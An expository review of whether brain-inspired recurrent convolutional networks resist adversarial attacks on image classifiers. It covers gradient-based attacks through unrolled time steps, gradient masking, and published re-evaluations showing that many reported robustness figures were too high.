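# Adversarial robustness of brain-inspired recurrent convolutional networks under strong attacks

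## Brain-inspired recurrent networks and the claim that they resist attacks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". Convolutional neural networks, a common type of classifier, borrow their basic layout from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. They are accurate on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows the network can make it label a horse as a ship by changing each pixel too slightly for a person to notice. One line of research tries to fix this by copying more of the visual system, such as connections between neighbouring units, feedback from later stages to earlier ones, filters modelled on cortical cells, and the uneven sampling of the retina. Many of the papers report networks that resist such attacks without having been trained on them, but the reliability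 of these results depends heavily on how strong the attacks used in testing were.

### From image to label, in one pass or several

A network receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters, each a small patch of weights, over this grid. At every position, it multiplies each filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. An activation function, typically one that replaces negative sums with zero, turns each sum into the activity of one unit. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so that edges combine into shapes and parts of objects. The last layer gives one score per category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer was. An algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the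 weights to lower it.

In a feedforward network each layer does this once and activity runs in one direction. A lateral connection links units of the same layer, so that a unit's activity depends on its neighbours' earlier activity. A feedback connection carries activity from a later layer back to an earlier one. A recurrent convolutional network has one or both, and applies the same weights over several time steps to one still image. With lateral connections, the basic update is:

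hₜ = f(W ∗ x + L ∗ hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here x is the layer's input, W the ordinary filters, and W ∗ x the input drive. The layer's activity at the previous step is hₜ₋₁, L holds the lateral weights, b is a constant offset and f is the activation function. If the activity starts at zero, the first step is an ordinary convolutional layer, and neighbours affect the result only from the second step on. Suppose a unit has an input drive of 1.0 and one neighbour with activity 0.6, connected by a lateral weight of −0.5. Its new state is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the neighbour has inhibited it, whereas a positive weight would have excited it. Feedback adds another term of the same form, with a higher layer's activity in place of hₜ₋₁.

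Any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of time steps can be unrolled into a deep feedforward network by writing out the steps as successive layers, which share weights. Residual networks are a standard type of deep feedforward classifier with shortcuts between layers. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, a review of recurrence in vision, Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out that residual networks become formally equivalent to recurrent networks when certain of their weights are identical. Adversarial attacks routinely fool residual networks, so repetition over time can hardly protect a network by itself. A recurrent design that resists attacks must do so because of what its extra connections compute.

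### What counts as an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, chosen to make a classifier err. The attacker looks for the δ that maximizes the loss within a perturbation budget ε. The most common budget uses the L-infinity norm, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which limits how much any single pixel value can change. On a 0 to 255 pixel scale, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight levels. An L2 budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so figures for the two budgets are not comparable.

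The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random δ inside the budget and repeats one step:

δₖ₊₁ = Proj(δₖ + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to δₖ))

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The attack moves every value a distance α in that direction, and Proj clips any change that exceeds the budget.

Adversarial attacks affect a network very differently from random noise. If a unit adds up all 3,072 numbers of a 32 × 32 colour image with weights of equal size w, random changes of ±ε mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about √3072 · εw, or 55εw. An attacker can choose the sign of each change so that they all push the sum in the same direction, which shifts it by 3,072εw. A network can therefore withstand heavy noise and still fail under an attack too small to see, so tests on noise, blur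 or bad lighting cannot replace tests with attacks.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. How informative robust accuracy is depends on what the attacker could use. A white-box attack uses the network's full structure, weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network, the surrogate, and tries it on another. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it faces; against a recurrent network, it might follow the gradient through every time step. Robust accuracy under any of these attacks is only an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. For example, an attack may fail only because the defence left it without a usable gradient, which is called gradient masking.

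### A yardstick: CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Most designs in this field have results on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten categories with 10,000 test images. The usual attack budget there is L-infinity 8/255, and the usual test is AutoAttack, a standard set of four automatic attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also invites adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack flags a result as possibly too high.

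An ordinarily trained network classifies well over 90% of the clean test images correctly, but about 0% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training has held up best as a defence. At each training step, an attack perturbs the images and the network learns from the perturbed versions. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this method to raise the best robust accuracy from about 71% to 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained a large residual network with a ten-step PGD attack on 500 million training samples, using seven synthetic images for every real CIFAR-10 image.

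Robustness of this kind also lowers clean accuracy. In the 2026 results of *VanillaBench*, which compares robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the loss was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points for directly matched models.

A brain-inspired network that has never trained on attacks could be interesting with accuracy well below 73.71%. Even 30% at 8/255 under a serious adaptive attack would be remarkable compared with zero. If accuracy is measured at a fraction of that budget, it should instead be compared with an adversarially trained network's accuracy at the same budget.

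### Why recurrence looked promising

The first argument is anatomical. Neurons in the visual cortex form cycles within local circuits, and most connections between areas run both ways. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte recount that well-timed interference with the feedback signals disturbs perception, so these cycles contribute to seeing. The classifiers that fail under attack are feedforward and lack such cycles.

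Researchers also point out that people seem untroubled by tiny perturbations. In 2020 Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, started from the apparent robustness of the primate ventral stream, the chain of cortical areas that recognises objects. A 2018 experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues links the observation to recurrence more directly. People who saw adversarial images too briefly for feedback to act were fooled by them more often than people without a time limit. Brief exposure also prevents other slow processes, including a second look, so the experiment only suggests that feedback helps people resist these images.

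Human robustness is less certain than it looks. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their best network and showed them to three members of their own team. Average accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. Assuming these viewers would have classified all the remaining images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The attack had made some images look like a different class. The perturbations were computed against a network, since nobody can take gradients through a person. What we know about human robustness therefore comes from transfer attacks, which are weaker than the white-box attacks used on the networks in the comparison.

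The third argument is that several time steps could let a network revise its interpretation of an image. A feedforward network must go from pixels to label in a single pass, whereas a recurrent one can start with a rough interpretation and refine it. Units that stand for incompatible readings of the image inhibit each other, compatible ones reinforce each other, and stray responses that the context does not support die away. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte give contours as an example. Repeatedly applying a lateral rule about which short edges belong together can trace a long outline that no single filter covers. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by a related idea. Its units synchronise with their neighbours and so compress what they represent, and the paper lists adversarial robustness among the gains.

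Feedback can also carry a prediction of the image itself. A network trained only to tell categories apart may rely on faint features that separate the training classes but explain little of the image, and an attacker can easily forge these. If the network's hypothesis about what the image shows has to explain the whole image, a faint forged feature should affect the classification less.

These are good reasons to expect recurrent networks to cope with noise or a partly hidden object, but weaker reasons to expect them to resist an attacker. The perturbed image usually remains the input at every step, and a white-box attacker can search for perturbations that the later steps leave uncorrected or even amplify. A trained network also may not settle on a stable interpretation. As the same review notes, the usual training method optimises the output only at the steps it evaluates, and the activity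 may drift right afterwards.

### What the reviews passed on

Reviews have spread the claim well beyond the papers that first made it, often with little evidence about attacks. The only such evidence in van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's review is one sentence citing two models that classify images using a generative model of the image. One of them, by Lukas Schott and colleagues, classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The reviewers themselves describe these as rather simple networks applied to easy problems. For lateral connections, they cite better recognition of occluded and otherwise degraded images, but no tests against attacks.

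*Advances in Brain-Inspired Deep Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense* (2024), a survey in the journal *Electronics*, goes much further and credits brain-inspired mechanisms with "clear advantages" over traditional defences under white-box attack. Most of its examples do not support that claim. The layers that imitate push–pull inhibition and the networks trained jointly on monkey brain recordings were tested on corrupted images, and the on- and off-centre filters were tested on changes of lighting. Its one example of lateral connections is a network with fixed excitation from near neighbours and inhibition from farther ones, and the results given for it cover learning speed, lighting, occlusion and clutter. The survey nevertheless concludes that the mechanism can strengthen networks against adversarial attacks. It reasons that "different noise types can be viewed as a form of adversarial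 attack", which is wrong by the arithmetic above.

The survey's main white-box example is VOneNet, a classifier whose first stage is a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1). Its designers, Dapello, Marques and colleagues, reported gains of 18% over the base networks and 3% over the best competing methods in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020). Both figures come from a benchmark that combines white-box attacks with common corruptions, so neither measures resistance to attacks alone.

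*Foveation* (2026), a review of models that sample an image finely at the centre and coarsely around it, again mentions the many works suggesting that foveation could help against adversarial images.

*Bio-inspired Robustness* (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2021), the most careful of the reviews, compares seven studies and tabulates the attacks used in each. For five of them, the strongest L-infinity attack on the hardest dataset was as follows.

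| Design | Dataset | Attack | Budget | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal and multi-scale sampling | ImageNet10 | PGD | 0.001 to 0.5 | 5 or 20 |
| V1 front end | ImageNet | PGD with averaged gradients | 1/1020 and 1/255 | 64 |
| Capsule network, used to detect attacks | SVHN | Customised PGD | 0.1 | 200 |
| Feedback that reconstructs the image | CIFAR-10 | Customised PGD | 8/255 | 7 |
| Model of the whole visual stream | ImageNet | PGD | Not given | Not given |

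The other two studies, one with mouse brain recordings and one with a sleep-like training phase, measured the size of perturbation needed to cause an error. Almost no two rows of the table are directly comparable. The capsule network's score measures attack detection rather than image classification. The perturbations in the last row were not computed against the model under test, so they amount to a transfer attack at best. The V1 front end scored nearly as well as adversarial training (51.1% against 52.3%) when its designers averaged over budgets and norms, but it trailed by 25 points at 1/255 when Machiraju and colleagues separated the L-infinity results.

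Only the feedback row meets the CIFAR-10 yardstick, and that result comes from an attack with only seven steps. The reviewers note that increasing the steps from 7 to 20 lowered the accuracy of an earlier, adversarially trained network by about five points. They also warn that an unrolled feedback network is so deep that gradients may vanish or explode on the way back to the image. Although they judge evaluations in the field often inconclusive, they conclude that feedback and noise "clearly" increase robustness, a stronger claim than their own table supports.

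A year later, in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, the same group (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2022) ran the missing test on four designs: the retinal sampling, the V1 front end, the reconstructing feedback network and a network trained to match activity in mouse V1. They used APGD, a stronger relative of PGD, together with techniques for breaking defences that hide their gradients. Robust accuracy was at least 3% below the published figures, and the paper singled out the feedback network. At small perturbation budgets, the four designs matched and sometimes beat adversarially trained versions of their base networks, and they lost little clean accuracy. At 4/255 and 8/255 they fell behind. The paper still recommends such models as a less computationally demanding alternative to adversarial training, but its results support this only for small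 perturbations. None of the four designs has learned lateral connections, so the study did not test whether networks with those connections resist strong attacks.

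## Attacking through every time step

A white-box attack uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel. In a feedforward network, a pixel affects the output through one pass up the layers. In most recurrent designs, the image enters again at every time step, while lateral and feedback connections still carry its earlier effects. If an attacker computes the gradient through only some of these paths, the gradient is wrong and the network looks more robust than it is.

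### The gradient of an unrolled network

Suppose a network runs for n steps and classifies the image from its activity at the last one. One step is hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, x), where h collects the activity of all the recurrent layers. An attacker with full access proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the perturbed image for all n steps.
2. Compute the loss from the output that the deployed network uses for its answer.
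3. Carry the gradient of this loss backwards from step n to step 1.
4. At each step on the way, add the image's direct effect on that step to a running total.
5. Take a PGD step along the sign of the total, and clip the perturbation to the budget.
6. Start again with the new perturbation.

Two Jacobians (matrices of partial derivatives) describe each step. Bₜ gives the response of the activity at step t to the image, and Aₜ its response to the activity one step earlier. If g is the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the final activity, a three-step network has the gradient

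dℓ/dx = gB₃ + gA₃B₂ + gA₃A₂B₁

The first term is the image's direct effect on the last step. The second is its effect on step 2, which A₃ carries forward, and the third is its effect on step 1, which A₂ and A₃ carry forward. In general,

dℓ/dx = Σₜ g Aₙ Aₙ₋₁ ⋯ Aₜ₊₁ Bₜ, with t running from 1 to n.

Backpropagation computes this sum without writing out the matrices. It adds gBₙ to the total, replaces g with gAₙ, and does the same for step n−1. For the lateral update in the introduction, Bₜ = DₜW and Aₜ = DₜL, where the diagonal matrix Dₜ holds the slope of each unit's activation function. With the usual activation function, the slope is 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one, so no gradient passes through a unit at any step where inhibition has silenced it.

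The products of A determine whether repetition dampens or amplifies a perturbation. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (Sofer, Shaked et al., 2025) proves a bound of the same form for a family of classical algorithms that refine an estimate by repeating one formula. The output can change by at most the size of the input change times a sum of such products. If each step adds the full input change and halves the change carried over from the previous step, this multiplier stays below 2 however long the algorithm runs. If each step instead enlarges the carried-over change by half, the multiplier reaches 113 after ten steps. The real effect may be much smaller than this upper bound, but attacks through the unrolled algorithms still shifted their solutions substantially, even though these algorithms had not been trained on data. Iterating towards a well-defined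 solution therefore does not by itself protect against attacks.

These products cause the vanishing and exploding gradients that Machiraju and colleagues warned of. With a factor of 0.5 per step, the effect of the first of ten steps shrinks to 0.002 of its original size. If the network receives the image at every step, the gradient still includes the later terms of the sum, but if it receives the image only at the start, the gradient depends entirely on the longest product.

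Memory is the other obstacle, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step. The worst cases are diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it over many denoising steps before passing the image to a classifier. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), five denoising steps of a 2 GB model took up to 25 GB. Checkpointing solves this by storing only the state between steps and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. It gives the exact gradient but takes more time. Even a nine-step purifier limited the attack in *Keep It Real* (2025) to 16 images a day on one A100 processor. A recurrent classifier that runs for ten steps on CIFAR-10 images needs far less memory and time, so its designers have little reason to use an approximate gradient.

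### A worked example

Take one pixel x and one unit that inhibits itself strongly, without an activation function:

h₀ = 0, hₜ₊₁ = x − 1.5hₜ

The first step gives h₁ = x and the second gives h₂ = x − 1.5x = −0.5x. If the network produces its output after two steps, the gradient has two terms. The pixel's direct effect on step 2 is +1, and its effect through step 1 is −1.5 × 1 = −1.5, so the gradient is −0.5.

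Suppose x = 1 and the attacker wants to raise h₂ with a budget of 0.1. The full gradient is negative, so the attack lowers the pixel to 0.9, and h₂ rises from −0.5 to −0.45. A truncated attack uses the gradient through the last step alone, which is +1, so it raises the pixel to 1.1, and h₂ falls to −0.55. More iterations do not help the truncated attack because it has already reached the limit of the budget in the wrong direction.

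| Step that decides | Activity | Full gradient | Gradient through the last step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5x | −0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | 1.75x | +1.75 | +1 |
| 4 | −1.625x | −1.625 | +1 |

The correct direction to push the pixel flips with every added time step, so an attacker who computes the exact gradient for three steps and uses it against a network that runs for four will also push the pixel the wrong way.

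The lateral weight of −1.5 is deliberately extreme. With a weight of −0.5, the activity after two steps is 0.5x, and the full and truncated gradients are both positive. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the truncated attack takes the same step as the full one. In a real network, truncation will usually get the sign right for some pixels and wrong for others, and how much this weakens the attack has to be measured.

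### Shortcuts that weaken the attack

Many recurrent classifiers give an output at every time step. The first output is the easiest to attack because the attacker does not need to unroll the network, but it is the wrong target if the last output determines the predicted class. Evaluators have to choose which output to attack in feedback networks such as CNN-F, which reconstructs the image.

Another shortcut is to stop the gradient at the loop by treating hₙ₋₁ as a constant, which takes one instruction in the code and removes every term except gBₙ. Milder versions keep the last few terms. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) measured how much this weakens an attack in a different setting, where the attacker plants fake user profiles and unrolls the recommender's training. Backpropagating through 5% of the training steps achieved 65% of the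 full attack's effect.

The opposite mistake is to follow the activity back through the loop but forget that the image enters at every step. This mistake produced one of the largest known overestimates of robustness. MimicDiffusion is a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to steer each denoising step. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%, but the attack's gradient did not include the path through the steering. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) added that path. Accuracy dropped to 25.78% when the defence took a majority vote over 128 random runs, and to 2.73% when a single wrong answer among the 128 counted as a success for the attacker.

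Evaluators also replace the loop with something simpler. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence forwards but uses the gradient of a stand-in on the way back, usually the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works against blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an image, and much less well against diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) compared BPDA with attacks using more accurate gradients at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A guided diffusion purifier called GDMP kept 75.59% accuracy under BPDA but 24.06% under an attack that differentiated through a shortened version of the denoising process. The accuracy of DISCO, a purifier that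 does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to zero when the attack used its true gradient.

The GDMP result shows that an attack with fewer steps than the deployed defence can be much better than one with no loop. Denoising in fewer, larger steps produces roughly the same image, whereas the unit in the worked example swings back and forth. The exact gradient is better still. Kassis and colleagues used it on GDMP and lowered the best earlier result for the shortened process from 24.53% to 19.53%.

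### Networks that run until they settle

Some recurrent networks have no fixed number of steps. A deep equilibrium model is defined as applying one layer until its activity stops changing, so the final state satisfies h\* = F(h\*, x), where x is the input image. In practice, a numerical solver searches for this fixed point directly. Perturbing the image changes x and therefore moves the fixed point itself, although researchers had hoped that fixed points would act as attractors and pull a slightly perturbed state back.

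The fixed point also offers a cheaper gradient. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

dh\*/dx = (I − A)⁻¹B

with both Jacobians taken at h\*. This is implicit differentiation. When repeated multiplication by A makes a change die away, (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + …, so the formula is the unrolled sum for an endless run near the fixed point. The memory it needs does not grow with the number of steps.

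The formula is correct only if the network has reached the fixed point. In the worked example, the equation h = x − 1.5h has the solution h = 0.4x, so implicit differentiation gives a gradient of +0.4. But the activity never reaches this solution, because each step multiplies its distance from the solution by −1.5. If the output is read after two steps, the actual gradient is −0.5, so the implicit gradient again moves the pixel in the wrong direction.

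Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found this failure in full-sized networks. They trained equilibrium models on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. In one model the solver ran for eight iterations and did not converge; applying the layer once more still changed the state by over three quarters of its size. PGD with the implicit gradient left accuracy at 79.97%, slightly above the clean accuracy of 78.24%, and using a thousand PGD steps instead of ten made no difference. Accuracy fell to 37.07% when PGD used a gradient obtained by unrolling a few more applications of the layer from the final state. Square, an attack that uses only the network's output scores, reduced it to 5.95%. PGD with the implicit gradient had therefore failed to find practically all of the adversarial images, and PGD with the unrolled gradient had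 failed to find many of them.

A solver with enough iterations to converge removes this error, but the implicit gradient still depends only on the final state. A defender can exploit this by reading the answer from an earlier state. Yang and colleagues tried this on a model with 50 iterations, and the early readout kept 75.25% accuracy under an attack on the final state. They then estimated gradients at the intermediate states by updating the backward equation alongside the forward solver. Accuracy fell to 12.44%, so most of the early readout's apparent robustness came from attacking the wrong state.

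Unrolling from an intermediate state can also produce a weak attack, as it did in another model that answered from its third state. Gradients unrolled from that state did less damage than those unrolled from the first, which did the most. A perturbation needs time to travel through the loop, so the evaluator has to try several starting points and keep the strongest attack. Yang and colleagues did this for three kinds of defence and found that averaging over all states held up better than an early readout or the ordinary final readout.

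The table compares its lowest results with adversarially trained feedforward networks of the same size.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium model, large | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Equilibrium model, extra large | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

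Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium models competitive, or even slightly more robust. The claim of greater robustness is based on the largest model's accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack, but ten-step PGD reduces accuracy more than AutoAttack does on both equilibrium models. Yang and colleagues suspect that AutoAttack overfits to the approximate gradients it receives. If we use the lower accuracy in each row, the equilibrium models trail by 1.4 and 0.5 points.

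The architecture also provided no robustness of its own. An equilibrium model with ordinary training reached 92.53% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, whether its prediction came from the final state or from the average. Any robustness in the other models came from adversarial training. In a follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this training controls the intermediate states too loosely. They report substantial gains from including randomly chosen intermediate states in the training loss.

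### Nine defences that compute at test time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on iterative computation as a defence. It re-examines nine published defences that run an iterative procedure on each test image, either to clean the image or to adjust the classifier's activity. None is a model of the cortex, but several rest on the argument for recurrence, that extra steps let a network correct the attack's effect on its initial response.

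For each defence, Croce and colleagues also attacked the static model, which is the same classifier without the extra computation. Their attacker knew everything except the random numbers. They chose the attack for each defence, mostly building on APGD and using BPDA or averaging over random runs where needed. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except for the closed-loop defence, which they tested at 2/255.

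| Defence | Published robust accuracy | Re-evaluated | Static model | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that settles to a stable point (SODEF) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop correction of activity | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Counter-perturbation against all classes (HD) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Counter-perturbation towards the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
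| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Purification by a trained discriminator, one step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Purification by a trained discriminator, ten steps | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purification by contrastive features | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Denoising by a score network (ADP) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every published figure was too high. The extra computation improved none of the five static models that were already robust, and it weakened four of them.

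Self-supervised purification repeatedly adjusts the image until two altered copies of it get similar outputs. Its published accuracy came from a one-step attack on the static model. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over the intermediate images, rather than using only the last one, and accuracy was 3.7% after 1,000 iterations. HD takes 20 steps to counteract a suspected attack. Its accuracy was 65.9% against perturbations made for the static model, compared with 63.0% for the static model itself, but fell to 61.1% against perturbations made for a five-step version of HD.

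The closed-loop defence corrects the activity of each layer, and its designers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because differentiating through the optimisation was too hard. Croce and colleagues instead treated the corrections as constants and used only the gradient of the final forward pass. In their reproduction of the defence, which began at 34.5% accuracy rather than the published 50%, this lowered accuracy to 9.5%, and APGD lowered it to 5.6%. So an attack can break a network without differentiating through its loop. An adversarial image is valid however the attacker found it, so wrong gradients make a robustness result unreliable only when the attack fails, and failed attacks are what papers on robust recurrent networks report.

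SODEF is the closest of the nine to a recurrent network. The activity in one of its layers evolves until it settles at a stable point, and its designers built these points to absorb perturbations. Part of its advantage came from the testing software, AutoAttack, which returns the unperturbed image when it fails to fool the model it attacks. A transfer test that takes its images from a robust model therefore uses mostly clean ones. SODEF scored 60.9% in such a test. When Croce and colleagues also transferred the failed perturbations, it scored 52.2%, below the static model.

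ADP was the exception, since its denoising raised a static model's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7% without adversarial training, though at 176 times the running time. It removes noise from an image in ten steps and averages over ten random runs. The original evaluation replaced the denoising with the identity when computing gradients, although differentiating through every step was possible. Croce and colleagues used the exact gradient, which cut the published accuracy by more than half. Their attack took only ten APGD steps, but Lee and Kim later obtained almost the same figure, 33.48%, with ordinary PGD.

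### Later re-evaluations

Lee and Kim also re-evaluated SODEF. Its designers had computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation backwards in time, but depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% with these gradients and 49.28% with direct backpropagation through the whole layer. The classifier without the layer had 53.69% accuracy. Adding the layer thus made the classifier less robust, by a wider margin than Croce and colleagues found.

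DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, was attacked several times with increasingly complete gradients. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), its designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with an estimated gradient. Lee and Kim lowered this to 46.84% by differentiating through a shortened denoising process. *DiffAttack* (2023) then split the backward pass into segments to fit the full process into memory, and other groups used checkpointing.

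Even these supposedly exact gradients contained mistakes. Kassis and colleagues found implementations in which rounding shifted the time steps between the forward and backward runs, and others that failed to reproduce the random numbers of the forward run. They repeated the strategy of *DiffAttack* with corrected code, counting an image as robust only if DiffPure classified it correctly in all ten random runs. By this standard, accuracy was 33.79% under an earlier implementation of the strategy and 15.63% under the corrected one. With a majority vote over the ten runs, it was 39.45%. Some robustness without adversarial training therefore remains at 8/255, although much of it comes from DiffPure's randomness. Kassis and colleagues also reduced majority-vote accuracy to about 3% with smooth, low-frequency changes, but they limited those changes by a measure of visual similarity, so the result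 is not comparable with those at 8/255.

The gap between transferred and adaptive attacks has persisted in recent work. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a wrapper for classifiers that keep adapting during use. Under transferred PGD or AutoAttack perturbations, the wrapped classifier kept about 73% accuracy, while the unwrapped one fell to 5% or less. Against an attack designed for the wrapper, only a small part of this advantage remained.

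An attack that uses exact gradients also needs enough iterations. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers for the web pages that AI agents read, using an attack that differentiated exactly through every denoising step. As a check, the evaluators extended the attack to 180 iterations on 20 pages and added a restart with APGD. Accuracy changed by only 2.5 points for one purifier but fell by a further 15 points for another.

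## When a failed attack means hidden gradients

Gradient masking can make PGD miss adversarial images well inside the perturbation budget, even when the attack backpropagates through every path in an unrolled network. A gradient describes only the effect of a vanishingly small change to the image, so it can mislead the attack if it is zero, differs from run to run or follows a tiny ripple in the loss.

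Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. They distinguish three causes, all of which can occur in the same recurrent network: operations without a usable slope, which shatter the gradient; randomness; and long computations, in which gradients vanish or explode.

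### Thresholds

In a spiking network, each unit has a membrane potential that rises with its input and decays over time. When the potential passes a threshold, the unit emits a spike and the potential resets. The unit's output is either 0 or 1, so a very small change in the potential almost never changes it, and the exact gradient with respect to every pixel is zero. A slightly larger change can still add or remove a spike, and enough such changes in spikes can change the network's answer.

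BPDA solves this problem by replacing the threshold with a smooth function in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues tested it on thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Under the designers' own attack, the defence had kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (8/255, rounded). BPDA, with a ramp in place of each jump, reduced this to 0%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% of an adversarially trained network without the encoding. That version had trained against the designers' weak attack and so had never learned to resist a strong one. The smooth function belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used replacements in both passes, their attacks became much weaker or failed, presumably because they were optimising against a different network.

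Training a spiking network also requires a stand-in slope, and attackers commonly reuse the one from training. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), this can make the attack ineffective and the network seem more secure than it is. Its evaluation therefore repeats each attack with several stand-ins until one succeeds.

### Noise and random starting states

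Some recurrent networks start from random activity or add noise at every step, so each run gives a different gradient. If the average gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and the random part has a standard deviation of 1, a single run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time.

Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over N runs before each attack step:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(x + δ, zᵢ)

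Here zᵢ denotes the random numbers of run i. Averaging shrinks the random part by a factor of √N, so the sign is correct 67% of the time with 20 runs and 84% with 100. The amount of computation grows in proportion to N. Croce and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed instead, which removes the randomness from the test.

Two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke relied mainly on noise. One switches off randomly chosen units, and its designers had attacked it with a single gradient step. Averaging gradients over ten runs reduced its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031. The other randomly resizes and pads ImageNet photographs. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". EoT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when an attack had to work in all ten runs to count as successful.

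In *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking*, Jiang and Zhang (2022) deliberately masked gradients by adding random noise to the membrane potentials of a spiking network, an approach inspired by rhythmic activity in the brain. Under five-step PGD at 8/255, the network kept 21.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.8% for an ordinary spiking network. They attribute the gain to the noise blurring the gradient, and EoT is meant to average out such noise.

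After training, they replaced the noise with a sine function of the potential, fitted to produce nearly the same spikes. The weights stayed the same and clean accuracy hardly changed, from 92.59% to 92.35%, but accuracy under five-step PGD rose to 57.1%. Since the two versions behave so similarly on clean images, most of this increase probably comes from the altered slopes, and an attacker who knows the weights can use other slopes instead.

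### Long computations

An image that only sets the network's initial state can lose its influence on the result, unlike one that enters at every step. If a unit's activity shrinks tenfold each step, only one ten-billionth (0.1¹⁰) of that influence is left after ten steps.

Such a unit is harmless, since its final activity really does hardly depend on the image. A unit with two resting points is different:

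h₀ = x, hₜ₊₁ = tanh(2.3hₜ)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The activity settles at 0.978 if it starts positive and at −0.978 if it starts negative. Near either point, each step shrinks differences in activity about tenfold. Lowering x from 0.05 to −0.05 flips the result after ten steps from 0.978 to −0.978, but the gradient at x = 0.05 is only about 0.00001, which suggests a change of about a millionth.

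PGD would still succeed here because it uses only the sign of the gradient. It fails when rounding turns such a small gradient into zero, or when numerical errors are larger than the gradient.

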